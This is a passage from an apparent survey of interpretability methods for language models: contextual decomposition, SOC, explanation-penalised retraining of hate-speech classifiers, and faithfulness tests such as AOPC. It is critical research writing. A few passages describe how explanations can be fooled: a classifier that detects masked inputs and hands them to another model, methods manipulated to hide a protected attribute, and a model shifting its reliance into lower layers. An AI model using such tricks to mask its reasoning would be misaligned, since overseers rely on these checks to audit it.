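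Results for later models are mixed. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-2 preferred the correct verb by a larger margin after plural subjects. They suggest that plural verbs may be the model's default and cite Jumelet and colleagues as finding the same in LSTMs, but that paper reports the opposite. The results of Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, support a singular default. They split the word vectors of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b into separate features and found that nearly all the features affecting verb number marked plural nouns.

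### "He" as the default

For gender, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", with 500 for each combination of male and female nouns. A second set replaced words like "father" with job titles that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Either "he" or "she" could correctly continue any of these sentences, so the table gives the percentage in which "he" scored higher.

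| Subject and other noun | Full model, job titles | Full model, gendered words | Subject only, gendered words | The same without output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.2 |
| male, female | 94.6 | 58.6 | 100 | 86.4 |
| female, male | 88.8 | 37.0 | 29.2 | 0.6 |
| female, female | 84.6 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 |

The LSTM clearly uses nouns like "father" and "woman" to choose between "he" and "she". If both nouns are female, it almost always gives "she" the higher probability. But with two stereotypically female job titles, it still gives "he" the higher probability 84.6% of the time. The model's bias terms alone favour "he" in every sentence.

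Part of this default comes from the output layer, where the bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Other things being equal, that difference makes "he" about five times as probable. A female subject nearly always favours "she" before this bias is added, but often not by enough to overcome it. "He" also occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text, but Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency does not directly determine the default.

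Speech translation shows a similar asymmetry. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) hid the 5% of the input most relevant to gender. This changed over 70% of feminine translations to masculine ones, but only about 30% of masculine translations to feminine ones. A masculine default would explain the difference, because a default doesn't depend on cues in the input.

### How strongly do two words interact?

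GCD traces a word's contribution to one prediction. To see whether an LSTM generally combines words along grammatical lines, one also needs the interaction between any two words, neighbours or not. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, calculate it by running CD three times, on word A, on word B and on both together. If h(A), h(B) and h(A, B) are the resulting parts of the LSTM's output vector, their *decompositional interdependence* (DI) is

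DI(A, B) = ‖h(A, B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A, B)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For example, if h(A) is (1, 1), h(B) is (2, 0) and h(A, B) is (3, 4), the difference is (0, 3), with length 3. The joint vector has length 5, so DI is 0.6. This is the familiar interaction as a fraction of the joint contribution. Because a length has no sign, DI cannot distinguish a word that reverses another from one that strengthens it.

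Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM on Wikipedia articles and measured DI in a separate collection of parsed English sentences. They defined syntactic distance as the number of links between two words in the dependency tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" but four from "the".

Words close together in a sentence interact more regardless of syntax, so the study compared only pairs the same number of words apart. It also separated open-class words, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions. Within these groups, DI broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, most clearly for words far apart in the sentence.

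This is better evidence that a model follows grammar than an explanation built on a parser's tree would be, because DI doesn't assume a tree and the LSTM never received one. However, the published curves show averages, so an individual sentence may not follow the pattern. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, later used a different interaction measure and found the same tendency in GPT-2 and, more strongly, in BERT.

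A model that has learned a rule can still get a low interaction score. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained an LSTM to recognise correctly nested brackets with 100% accuracy, which requires matching each bracket with its partner. They then ranked the interactions on a scale where 1 means that partners always interact most strongly and about 0.5 is chance. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.555 when zero vectors replaced the missing brackets, but 1.000 when brackets of the other type replaced them. They did not test DI or other methods based on CD.

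### Correct totals, uncertain shares

Saphra and Lopez describe two possible errors in CD. First, β and γ may not add up to the model's real output. In their experiments, this error averaged less than 0.001% of the size of the logits. Second, CD may divide the credit wrongly between the phrase and its interactions with other words, so that the phrase's score includes effects of the context. Jin and colleagues raised the same objection. Saphra and Lopez call this second error crucial for DI but do not estimate its size.

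A correct total therefore doesn't show that the shares are correct. For example, the formula in their appendix for dividing a σ, as printed, gives two inputs equal shares whatever their values, probably by mistake. In the earlier tanh example with inputs of 1 and −2, both would get −0.381. These shares add up to the correct output of −0.762, but the first input should have received +0.482.

Even with the correct formula, the surrounding words can affect DI. Suppose that A and B each contribute 1 to the input of a tanh. If the rest of the text contributes 0, CD gives each word 0.482 and the pair 0.964, so DI is 0 and the words appear not to interact. If the rest contributes −2, each word gets 0.762 and the pair still gets 0.964, so DI is 0.58 and the words appear to interact strongly. Averaging over many sentences may reduce this effect, but a DI value for one pair in one sentence is hard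 to trust.

The gender experiment shows a similar dependence in practice. The score of a female subject favoured "he" in 29.2% of sentences when the other noun was male and in 77.2% when it was female. Some of this dependence is intentional, because GCD lets the context act on the phrase through the gates. Still, a CD or GCD score describes only a phrase's share of one prediction in one context.

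In an earlier version of the paper, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), Saphra and Lopez argue that CD works because LSTMs behave almost linearly on natural text. This near-linearity makes large errors less likely, but they can still occur, as CD's failure on the subtraction task of Arras and colleagues shows.

### Do LSTMs learn long dependencies from short phrases?

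The English results describe an LSTM after training, but Saphra and Lopez also wanted to know how it learns during training. They suspected that it learns short phrases first and then builds longer dependencies from them. For example, it might learn to represent "Socrates is mortal" before it learns that "either" in front of such a phrase requires an "or" after it.

They tested this with an artificial text of a million symbols, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted 1,000 sequences into it, each made up of an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol, with the opening and closing symbols standing for "either" and "or". There were 100 different spans, each used ten times. In one version of the text, the spans appeared only in these sequences, while in the other, each span also appeared 1,000 times outside them, often enough for the LSTM to memorise it.

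The LSTM with familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but only when the test text used the same spans. With new random spans, it never learned to predict the symbol. But CD showed that in this LSTM, the opening symbol alone did predict the closing symbol at the right place, and earlier in training than in the other LSTM. DI between the opening symbol and the span was also much higher in this LSTM, and it increased during training.

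Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM used the familiar spans as scaffolding for the longer rule. They acknowledge that the LSTM may instead have learned faster because familiar spans cause smaller prediction errors, which interfere less with the training signal that links the closing symbol to the opening one. Their conclusion therefore depends mainly on the CD and DI results, which rely on a division of credit whose error Saphra and Lopez did not measure.

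An LSTM that had memorised each opening symbol and span as one sequence would also fail on new spans and show a high DI. Only the CD score of the opening symbol by itself is evidence against this explanation. Training an LSTM on the spans first and introducing the rule later would test the order of learning more directly.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to English. Saphra and Lopez did not track DI during training on English text, and they point out that real phrases are predictable for reasons other than memorisation. Other networks may learn differently. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on artificial grammars learned all parts of a grammar in parallel.

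## Can phrase scores be used to correct a misled model?

When an explanation shows that a classifier relies on a word it should ignore, a developer will want to fix the classifier. One way is to include the explanation in the training. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a prediction loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the correct labels. The corrected version adds a second term:

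total loss = prediction loss + λ · distance(explanation, target).

The explanation is the score a method gives to a chosen word or phrase, the target is the score it should have, and λ sets how much the second term counts. For a word that should have no effect, the target is zero. If λ is 0.1 and the distance is the squared score, the penalty for such a word is 0.4 when it scores 2 and 0.1 when it scores 1. The scores must be differentiable, as SOC and CD scores are, so that training can compute how a small change in each weight would change them.

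### Names of groups in hate-speech detection

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, by Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, used such a penalty on BERT classifiers that detect hate speech. Hateful posts often name social groups, and the classifiers had learned to treat the names as signs of hate whatever the context. For example, BERT flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans. SOC scores, which average the effect of masking a word over sampled contexts, showed this pattern. "Jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" were among the twenty words that counted most towards "hate", alongside slurs.

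The main dataset was the Gab Hate Corpus, with 24,353 training posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. The second dataset had 7,896 training sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 1,059 of them hateful. Kennedy and colleagues picked 25 group names from the top-weighted words of a logistic regression trained on Gab, and used 10 of them for Stormfront. The penalty was the sum of the squared SOC scores of the listed names in a post, multiplied by a strength α. To save time, they sampled 5 contexts per name during training, but one pass through the Gab data still took about 20 minutes instead of 5.

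They also collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 names (for Stormfront, 5,000 articles containing the 10 names). They assumed that these articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so every "hate" label counts as a false positive. The table compares the SOC penalty with deleting the names from all the texts and with penalising ordinary occlusion scores. F1 scores are percentages.

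| Method | Gab, F1 | Gab, news wrongly flagged | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On Gab, the weak SOC penalty removed about a quarter of the false positives and the strong one more than half. The differences in F1 between these two and plain BERT are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.1 points for plain BERT. But the strong penalty caught 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% for deletion, while flagging about as few news articles. Whether a post is hateful often depends on whom it is about, and a classifier can't use that information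 if the names are deleted.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the SOC penalty lets the classifier combine a name with its context. Suppose a name raises the logit for "hate" by 2 next to an insult and lowers it by 2 in neutral contexts. If both kinds of context are equally common in the samples, the SOC score is zero and so is the penalty. An occlusion penalty would apply in both cases because it uses only the real sentence. The lower F1 on Gab with the occlusion penalty fits this explanation.

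The penalty also changed which words mattered most. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in the SOC ranking, and "poisoned" and "blamed" entered the top twenty, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned from context. But so did "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which look more like accidents of the data. An antisemitic slur that was not on the list fell by 90 places, though a hate-speech detector should react to it.

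### Planted words

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to CD, which splits a network's state into the part that comes from a phrase and the rest. Its method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), penalises the absolute difference between the CD score and its target. Earlier methods penalised gradients, so training had to compute gradients of gradients. CD scores come from the forward pass through the network, so CDEP avoids this step and can retrain only the last layers with little compute.

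In their text experiments, they planted misleading words in the SST training set and trained an LSTM with and without the penalty. The test set lacked the planted link between word and label. The last two columns show test accuracy in per cent.

| Planted signal | Training sentences affected | No penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" if positive, "video" if negative | 100% | 56.6 | 75.4 |
| "a" if positive, "the" if negative | 27% | 57.8 | 68.2 |
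| "she" if positive, "he" if negative | 2% | 64.2 | 78.0 |

For the pronouns, the accuracy covers only test sentences that contain them. The penalty clearly improved accuracy in all three cases but did not fully restore it. The LSTM of Murdoch and colleagues, trained on unaltered SST, reached 87.2%.

Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with other penalties only on images, so their text results don't show that CD is a better score to penalise than any other. On digits whose misleading colours changed at test time, CDEP reached 31.0% accuracy, while two gradient-based penalties reached 0.2% and 10.0%. All three did about equally well when the misleading signal was a grey patch in a corner. The text experiments also lack the simplest baseline, deleting "text" and "video" from the reviews, which would have removed the first signal completely.

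Both studies penalised single words in their text experiments, although SOC and CD can score phrases. CDEP's formula accepts any group of features, so a developer could set a target for a phrase or an interaction. The closest test of this on text is the Mahé experiment, in which Tsang and colleagues retrained an LSTM to reverse wrong interactions.

### Does a lower score mean that the model stopped using the word?

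Training with a penalty on a phrase's score can lower the score without changing the network's behaviour in the intended way. Suppose a harmless sentence with a group name has a logit of 2 for "hate", and a logit of 0 when padding replaces the name. Occlusion gives the name a score of 2, the difference between the two. Training can bring this score to zero by lowering the first logit to 0, as intended, or by raising the second to 2, in which case the classifier still flags the sentence. The prediction loss does little to prevent the second outcome because real posts don't have padding in place of a word.

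CD leaves a different loophole because it credits the rest of the text with any term that multiplies a word's contribution by that of its surroundings. An LSTM could keep relying on "video" through those terms while the word's own score fell to zero.

The fall of "muslim" in the SOC ranking is therefore weak evidence, because training pushed that score down directly. The false positives on news articles and the accuracy on SST without the planted link are much better evidence, because the penalty did not act on them directly. Both improved, so these classifiers changed their behaviour. The improvement on news can't come merely from labelling fewer texts as hateful, because the penalised classifiers caught slightly more of the hateful Gab posts than plain BERT.

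Other explanation methods have failed this test. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites earlier work that found many standard methods could be manipulated to hide the importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, with little change in the model's output.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for the same problem in text classifiers. They trained a variant of RoBERTa on SST-2 with a penalty that pushed its word scores towards the words people consider relevant to the label. They then scored the words with methods the penalty had not used, including DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the whole network, much as CD does for a phrase. The first two columns show how well the scores pick out the relevant words, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other two show F1 in per cent.

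| Training | Top-layer attention | DecompX | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Strict penalty on attention in all layers | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

A penalty on top-layer attention made the attention weights look sensible, but DecompX showed almost no change in which words the model relied on. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had "hidden" its use of other words in the lower layers. A strict penalty on attention combined across all layers made the model rely more on the relevant words, but its F1 fell on SST and on all four sets of reviews from other sources. The small gain on IMDB in the second row therefore probably does not come from better reasons for the predictions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the penalty mainly prevented the occasional training run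 that generalised badly.

The result applies less directly to SOC, which compares the outputs of the whole network, so a classifier can't avoid the penalty by moving its use of a word to a lower layer. Requiring a model to match human judgments for every word is also much more demanding than requiring it to give 25 names a score of zero. Even so, the experiment shows why a correction needs to be checked with both a second explanation method and new data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) likewise found that training with human-marked words can improve classification in a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and models.

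### Attempts to repeat the hate-speech result

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments of Kennedy and colleagues, largely with the original code. On Gab, all their F1 scores were lower than the published ones, but the weak SOC penalty still raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and reduced false positives on news from 29.5% to 25.4%. On Stormfront, the strong penalty left F1 about the same and increased false positives from 8.1% to 9.1%.

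Purohit and colleagues count the Stormfront result as reproduced and the Gab result as not reproduced, but their figures suggest almost the opposite. The main claim they tested for Gab was that a model catches more hateful posts with the SOC penalty than with the names deleted. In their runs, it caught 66% with the penalty and 56% with the names deleted, a larger gap than in the original.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020), by a group that includes several of the original researchers, provides more support. They trained RoBERTa on half of the Gab data with an occlusion penalty. The false positive rate on news fell from 31.5% to 16.0%, while F1 stayed at about 38. In a second experiment, they trained with the penalty on one half of the data, then continued on the other half without it. The resulting classifier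 wrongly flagged 18.6% of the news texts, compared with 24.7% when neither stage used a penalty. The effect persisted after the penalty was removed, which is further evidence that training had changed more than the explanation. However, the penalty did not work against gender bias.

Two independent groups got worse results on other datasets. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) used the SOC penalty as a baseline in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They measured bias on artificial sentences in which each group name appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one that contains the same group name.

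On English tweets about women, the SOC penalty raised AUC from 71.0% to 78.1%, but F1 on real tweets fell from 70.2 to 60.5. On a dataset with many target groups, AUC fell from 69.4% to 56.2%, close to guessing. The results also varied greatly between runs. The researchers who ran these tests also proposed their own method, which needs no word list because it encourages the model to draw on a wider context for every word. It reached AUCs of 80.1% and 74.3% on the two datasets, with no loss of F1.

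In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on one hate-speech dataset and tested them on another, for six pairs of datasets. Plain BERT had an average F1 of 57.3 over the two classes. The SOC penalty lowered it to 54.3 with the full list of names and to 56.0 with names chosen for each dataset. The original study had already found mixed results. The strong penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2 for a classifier trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but raised it from 53.8 to 56.8 for one trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

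The loss may come from SOC or its settings rather than from penalising names. When Bose and colleagues penalised a combined list of group names using attention weights scaled by their gradients, the average rose to 58.8.

### Choosing what to penalise

A penalty on a fixed list of words can correct only for the words that somebody thought to include. Attanasio and colleagues tested this by removing "woman" and "women" from the list before training on the tweets about women. AUC fell to 68.6%, below that of plain BERT trained without the penalty, and F1 dropped to 43.7.

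Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, found that Kennedy and colleagues' list left out some group names that pushed BERT strongly towards "hate" and included others that had less effect. They build the list automatically during training. Their program first finds words that often appear in harmless posts flagged as hateful, which narrows the search to about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It then computes SOC scores for these words and keeps the high-scoring ones. This method can't find words that lead to a correct label for a bad reason, because it starts from the classifier's mistakes. They also found that penalising a word affects other words with related meanings, which may explain why the unlisted slur lost importance.

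Bose and colleagues also update the list after each pass through the training data. They find words that contribute to errors on a small labelled sample from the new dataset and penalise those words in the next pass. This brought the average F1 to between 58.4 and 58.9, depending on the scoring method, and adding the fixed lists raised the best result to 59.0. The gain over plain BERT is under two points, and the method needs labelled examples of the kind of text the classifier will be used on.

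A word can also be linked to a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore first searches the data for misleading links, then uses causal tests to find which of them the classifier uses.

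## Do the explanations reflect the model, and do they help people?

It makes sense to correct a model using its phrase scores only if the scores accurately reflect how the model makes predictions. Interpretability researchers call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. Suppose an LSTM has learned from planted words, like those Rieger and colleagues used, that "video" marks a negative review. A faithful explanation gives "video" a strongly negative score, which looks odd to a reader. An explanation that highlights "dull" instead looks more plausible but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

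Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the correct score for a phrase in a trained network. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most tests therefore give only a rough idea of how methods compare. Arras and colleagues avoided the problem by using arithmetic tasks, but researchers mostly rely on the correlation tests and AOPC for real text.

### Sensible scores for a model that isn't sensible

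The correlation tests compare a method's scores with human phrase labels or with the weights of a logistic regression, neither of which depends on the model being explained. A program that ignored the model and printed the human labels would get a perfect phrase correlation for BERT, an LSTM or even a network with random weights.

A model's reasons can be very different from a person's. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to 65.7% accuracy on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. When they replaced the questions with empty strings, BERT still chose the same answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful explanation would often give the question little weight, but a comparison with human explanations would count that as an error.

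Ju and colleagues see some value in the comparison. Methods like occlusion never use the human labels, so when their scores agree with the labels, the agreement probably comes from the model. This is a fair reason to count a high correlation in a method's favour, but it doesn't help much in ranking two methods, because the one with the lower correlation may have captured more of the model's oddities.

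Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on reversed labels for isolated words. Direct Feed had a low correlation on this model but described it correctly, because the LSTM did misclassify words that stood alone. SOC, which scores words inside sentences, was also correct, but only its scores agreed with ordinary English.

Logistic regression weights have a similar fault because, as Arras and colleagues objected, a network's word scores may differ from them for good reason. A method that correctly scored each word's effect on BERT could therefore correlate less with those weights than a method that missed BERT's peculiarities.

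High agreement with people on single words also doesn't guarantee high agreement on groups of words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared human annotations with explanations made of pairs of interacting phrases, for BERT on a task like MNLI. The best agreement was 78.3% for individual words but 57.4% for the interactions.

### Is AOPC just another explanation method?

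Unlike the correlation tests, AOPC uses the model itself, but Ju and colleagues point out that AOPC is also an attribution method. When it deletes a single word, the fall in probability is that word's leave-one-out score. AOPC therefore measures how closely a method's ranking agrees with a generalised form of leave-one-out.

To show how much this matters, they tested three methods on BERT with SST-2 and varied how the test changed the text. Marg is a relative of occlusion that replaces a word with likely substitutes that BERT predicts and averages over them. Higher is better in every column.

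| Method | Delete the top words | Replace the top words with likely ones | Pad the least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the test that changes the text in the way most similar to its own. HEDGE, which scores a phrase by padding everything else, won when the test padded the unimportant words but came last on the other tests. A related measure, the area under the probability curve as more words are changed, gave the same three winners. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank methods, because nobody can show that one way of changing the text is the faithful one.

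A year later, Ju and colleagues nevertheless used AOPC to test their groups of non-adjacent words. They ran the test with both deletion and padding, and argued that the comparison was fair because they had introduced no new way of scoring words that could have an advantage on the test. This argument is convincing for their comparison of leave-one-out with and without groups, but less so for their comparison with HEDGE, whose scores resemble neither version of the test.

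AOPC-style tests can also conflict with a known right answer. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial time series in which the informative stretches were known in advance. The explanations were better for one of the two classes in seven of eight datasets when judged against these stretches, but better for the other class in six of the eight when judged by changing the input. The data were not text, but the reversal does not seem specific to time series.

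### Texts the model has never seen

A film review with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the predicted probability falls, the missing words may have been evidence for the prediction, or the model may be handling an unfamiliar input badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. Occlusion scores for an ordinary classifier fail the second condition, even if they predict AOPC well.

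*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a test that sets a random share of the numbers in a word's vector to zero, in proportion to the word's score, instead of deleting the word. A word with a score of 0.8 has about 80% of its numbers set to zero. This keeps the input closer to the original than deletion does, though the model still was not trained on partly zeroed vectors.

Ju and colleagues describe an attack that hides a model's behaviour. A classifier detects texts with missing words and passes them to a second, unrelated model, so occlusion explains the wrong one. They argue that the attack fails if users can inspect the model's structure, and that there is no compelling reason to use explanations without inspecting it. This is a good answer for researchers who can access the network, but not for customers who see only its outputs.

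### A ceiling that depends on the model

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect explanation can get a poor result on the version of AOPC that averages over all the removal steps. One of the paper's invented models adds up contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from four features, and another adds up 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For both, the correct scores are the exact contributions. Removing the features in order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.75, and the second's by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.90. The second AOPC is higher only because that model relies on fewer features.

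The interactions that a tree is supposed to show also affect the highest possible score on AOPC, the measure that researchers use to judge the tree. If either of two words is enough to support a prediction, removing one changes nothing, but if the model needs both, removing one has the same effect as removing both. In two more four-feature examples, the highest possible AOPC was 0.6 for a model that needed only one of the two features and 0.925 for a model that needed both.

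The differences are large in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. HEDGE's slightly higher AOPC on BERT than on the LSTM in the original paper is therefore no evidence that it explains BERT better. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result between the limits for its model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

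With limits of 0.05 and 0.30, an AOPC of 0.25 becomes 0.80. With limits of 0.05 and 0.80, it becomes 0.27.

Their results also partly support AOPC. Rescaling often changed which model seemed best explained, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods within one model. When the test removed the highest-scored words first, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.81 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Different ceilings therefore don't invalidate a comparison of HEDGE and LIME on the same BERT. But rescaling doesn't change how the test removes words, so the test is still biased towards methods that resemble it.

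*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) points out that AOPC rises with the number of words changed, which gives explanations made of long phrases an unfair advantage. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the same number of words for every method. Their experiment with randomly merged groups also comes closest to testing a tree with AOPC, since HEDGE's published AOPC doesn't depend on its groups.

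### Should a small change leave the explanation alone?

Some researchers instead test whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Singh and colleagues tested ACD on images of digits that had been altered to change the network's prediction, for example from 0 to 6. They took the stability of ACD's trees as a sign that the trees capture fundamental features and ignore noise. But a faithful explanation should reflect some of the change in the prediction, so a very stable tree could also have missed what fooled the network.

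A model's reasons may change even when its prediction doesn't. Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose reasons are partly visible, because one component selects 20% of the words and the other receives only those. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selection. For 31.8% of SST-2 sentences, they found a rewording that replaced 10% of the words and led to a selection with no overlap with the original one. An explanation that changed completely between the two versions of these sentences would have been correct.

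### Rankings that change between papers

In Murdoch and colleagues' 2018 study, CD had the highest word correlation on SST, at 0.758, compared with 0.510 for occlusion. When Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019, CD got 0.623 and occlusion 0.649. They used a different LSTM, with an accuracy of 82% rather than 87.2%.

The weaker LSTM may explain the rise in occlusion's correlation. Its 82% accuracy is about what Murdoch and colleagues' logistic regression achieved, so it may do little more than add up word weights. Occlusion recovers those weights exactly in a purely additive model. But CD should also do well on such a model, so the fall in its correlation is harder to explain. Differences in implementation could be responsible. Because a lead of 0.25 for one LSTM disappeared for another, it is risky to generalise from the much smaller leads in other comparisons.

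AOPC rankings are no more stable. The table shows results for BERT on SST after deleting 20% of the words.

| | Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Ju and colleagues, 2021 | Ju and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's accuracy | 92.4% | 86.4% | 91.7% |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.441 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.541 | 0.420 |
| LIME | 0.134 | – | 0.497 |

HEDGE beats leave-one-out in the first and last columns but clearly loses in the middle one, even though the same research group produced the results in the last two columns. This may be partly because the 2022 test removed whole groups for HEDGE. LIME goes from far behind to first place.

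Researchers also disagree about what faithfulness means in practice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the common criteria can rank the same two explanations differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that some tests are trivial for certain methods. For example, integrated gradients passes by construction a test of whether the word scores add up to the change in output. Despite the criticism of AOPC, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still measure faithfulness with versions of it.

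### Can people pick the better model?

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning class. For the text part, they made a weaker copy of their SST model by shuffling 25% of its weights, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. In each question, the students saw explanations of both models' predictions for two sentences and had to say which model was more accurate overall. Each model was right about only one of the two sentences, so the students couldn't just choose the one with more correct answers.

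Each student answered 36 such questions, three for each of four methods (ACD, CD, integrated gradients and occlusion) on each of three datasets (SST, images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet). On SST, only ACD and CD did better than guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. The methods performed similarly on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, but its leads over the other methods were not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

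This task gives some evidence about faithfulness. An explanation that ignored the model would look the same for both models, and the students would be right half the time. The comparison with CD is the most informative for hierarchical explanations, because ACD adds a tree to CD scores. For text, the study found no clear benefit from the tree, but it could easily have missed one. Eleven students answered three questions for each method, and with only 33 answers per method, a gap would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

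### Guessing what the model predicted

Chen and colleagues hired nine crowd workers to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. The workers saw each review and the words or phrase that a method had scored highest, up to five words in total. They answered "positive" or "negative", or "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The share of answers that matched the model's prediction was 0.89 for HEDGE, 0.85 for LIME, 0.82 for leave-one-out, 0.78 for SampleShapley, 0.68 for ACD and 0.56 for Kernel SHAP.

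HEDGE led LIME by the equivalent of four reviews in a hundred, and Chen and colleagues report no significance test. The workers saw one short phrase rather than a tree, so the study tests how well each method picks an informative phrase. LIME, which scores only single words, did nearly as well as HEDGE and much better than ACD.

The task is also easier than it sounds, because a method can use the model's prediction to choose the phrase. HEDGE chooses the phrase that the model most confidently assigns to the predicted class. A program that printed "great film" for every positive prediction and "terrible film" for every negative one would score close to 1 without explaining anything.

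When the workers saw HEDGE explanations of the other models, they matched the CNN's predictions 84% of the time and BERT's only 75%. BERT was the most accurate of the three models, so Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possibility is that five words are too few to show why BERT chose a label, since it seems to use more of the context. The study didn't test workers without explanations, but the models' accuracy gives some idea of how they would have done. A worker who ignored the phrase and labelled every review correctly would have matched the LSTM 87% of the time and BERT 97%, so reading the review would have been a much better guide to BERT's predictions than the explanation.

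People find it harder to learn from explanations how a model will treat new texts. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowd workers each studied 60 film reviews, 40 of them with an explanation of a classifier's prediction. The workers then guessed the classifier's output for 20 reviews without explanations. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after seeing attention weights and 75% after seeing random explanations. The differences were not statistically significant. These explanations were word-level, and the experiments on ACD, SOC and HEDGE include no comparable study of trees.

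### More trust or better-placed trust?

The students in the ACD study also ranked the four methods by how much each explanation made them trust the model, using three predictions from each dataset. ACD ranked higher than every other method on SST and ImageNet (p < 0.005), and its average rank on ImageNet was 3.5 out of 4, with 4 being the best. On handwritten digits, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion but not the other two methods.

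Jin and colleagues followed the same procedure. For BERT on SST, their subjects trusted SOC significantly more than ACD or GradSHAP. For an LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked highest, significantly ahead of CD and Direct Feed. Jin and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The SST explanations all used the dataset's own parse trees, so subjects compared scores for the same groups of words, and the comparison didn't test whether a tree helps.

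Both studies measure how much trust an explanation creates, but trust is useful only if people withhold it when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 reviews out of 100, and people accept 70% of its predictions whether they are right or wrong. They accept 56 right predictions and 14 wrong ones. Now compare two explanations:

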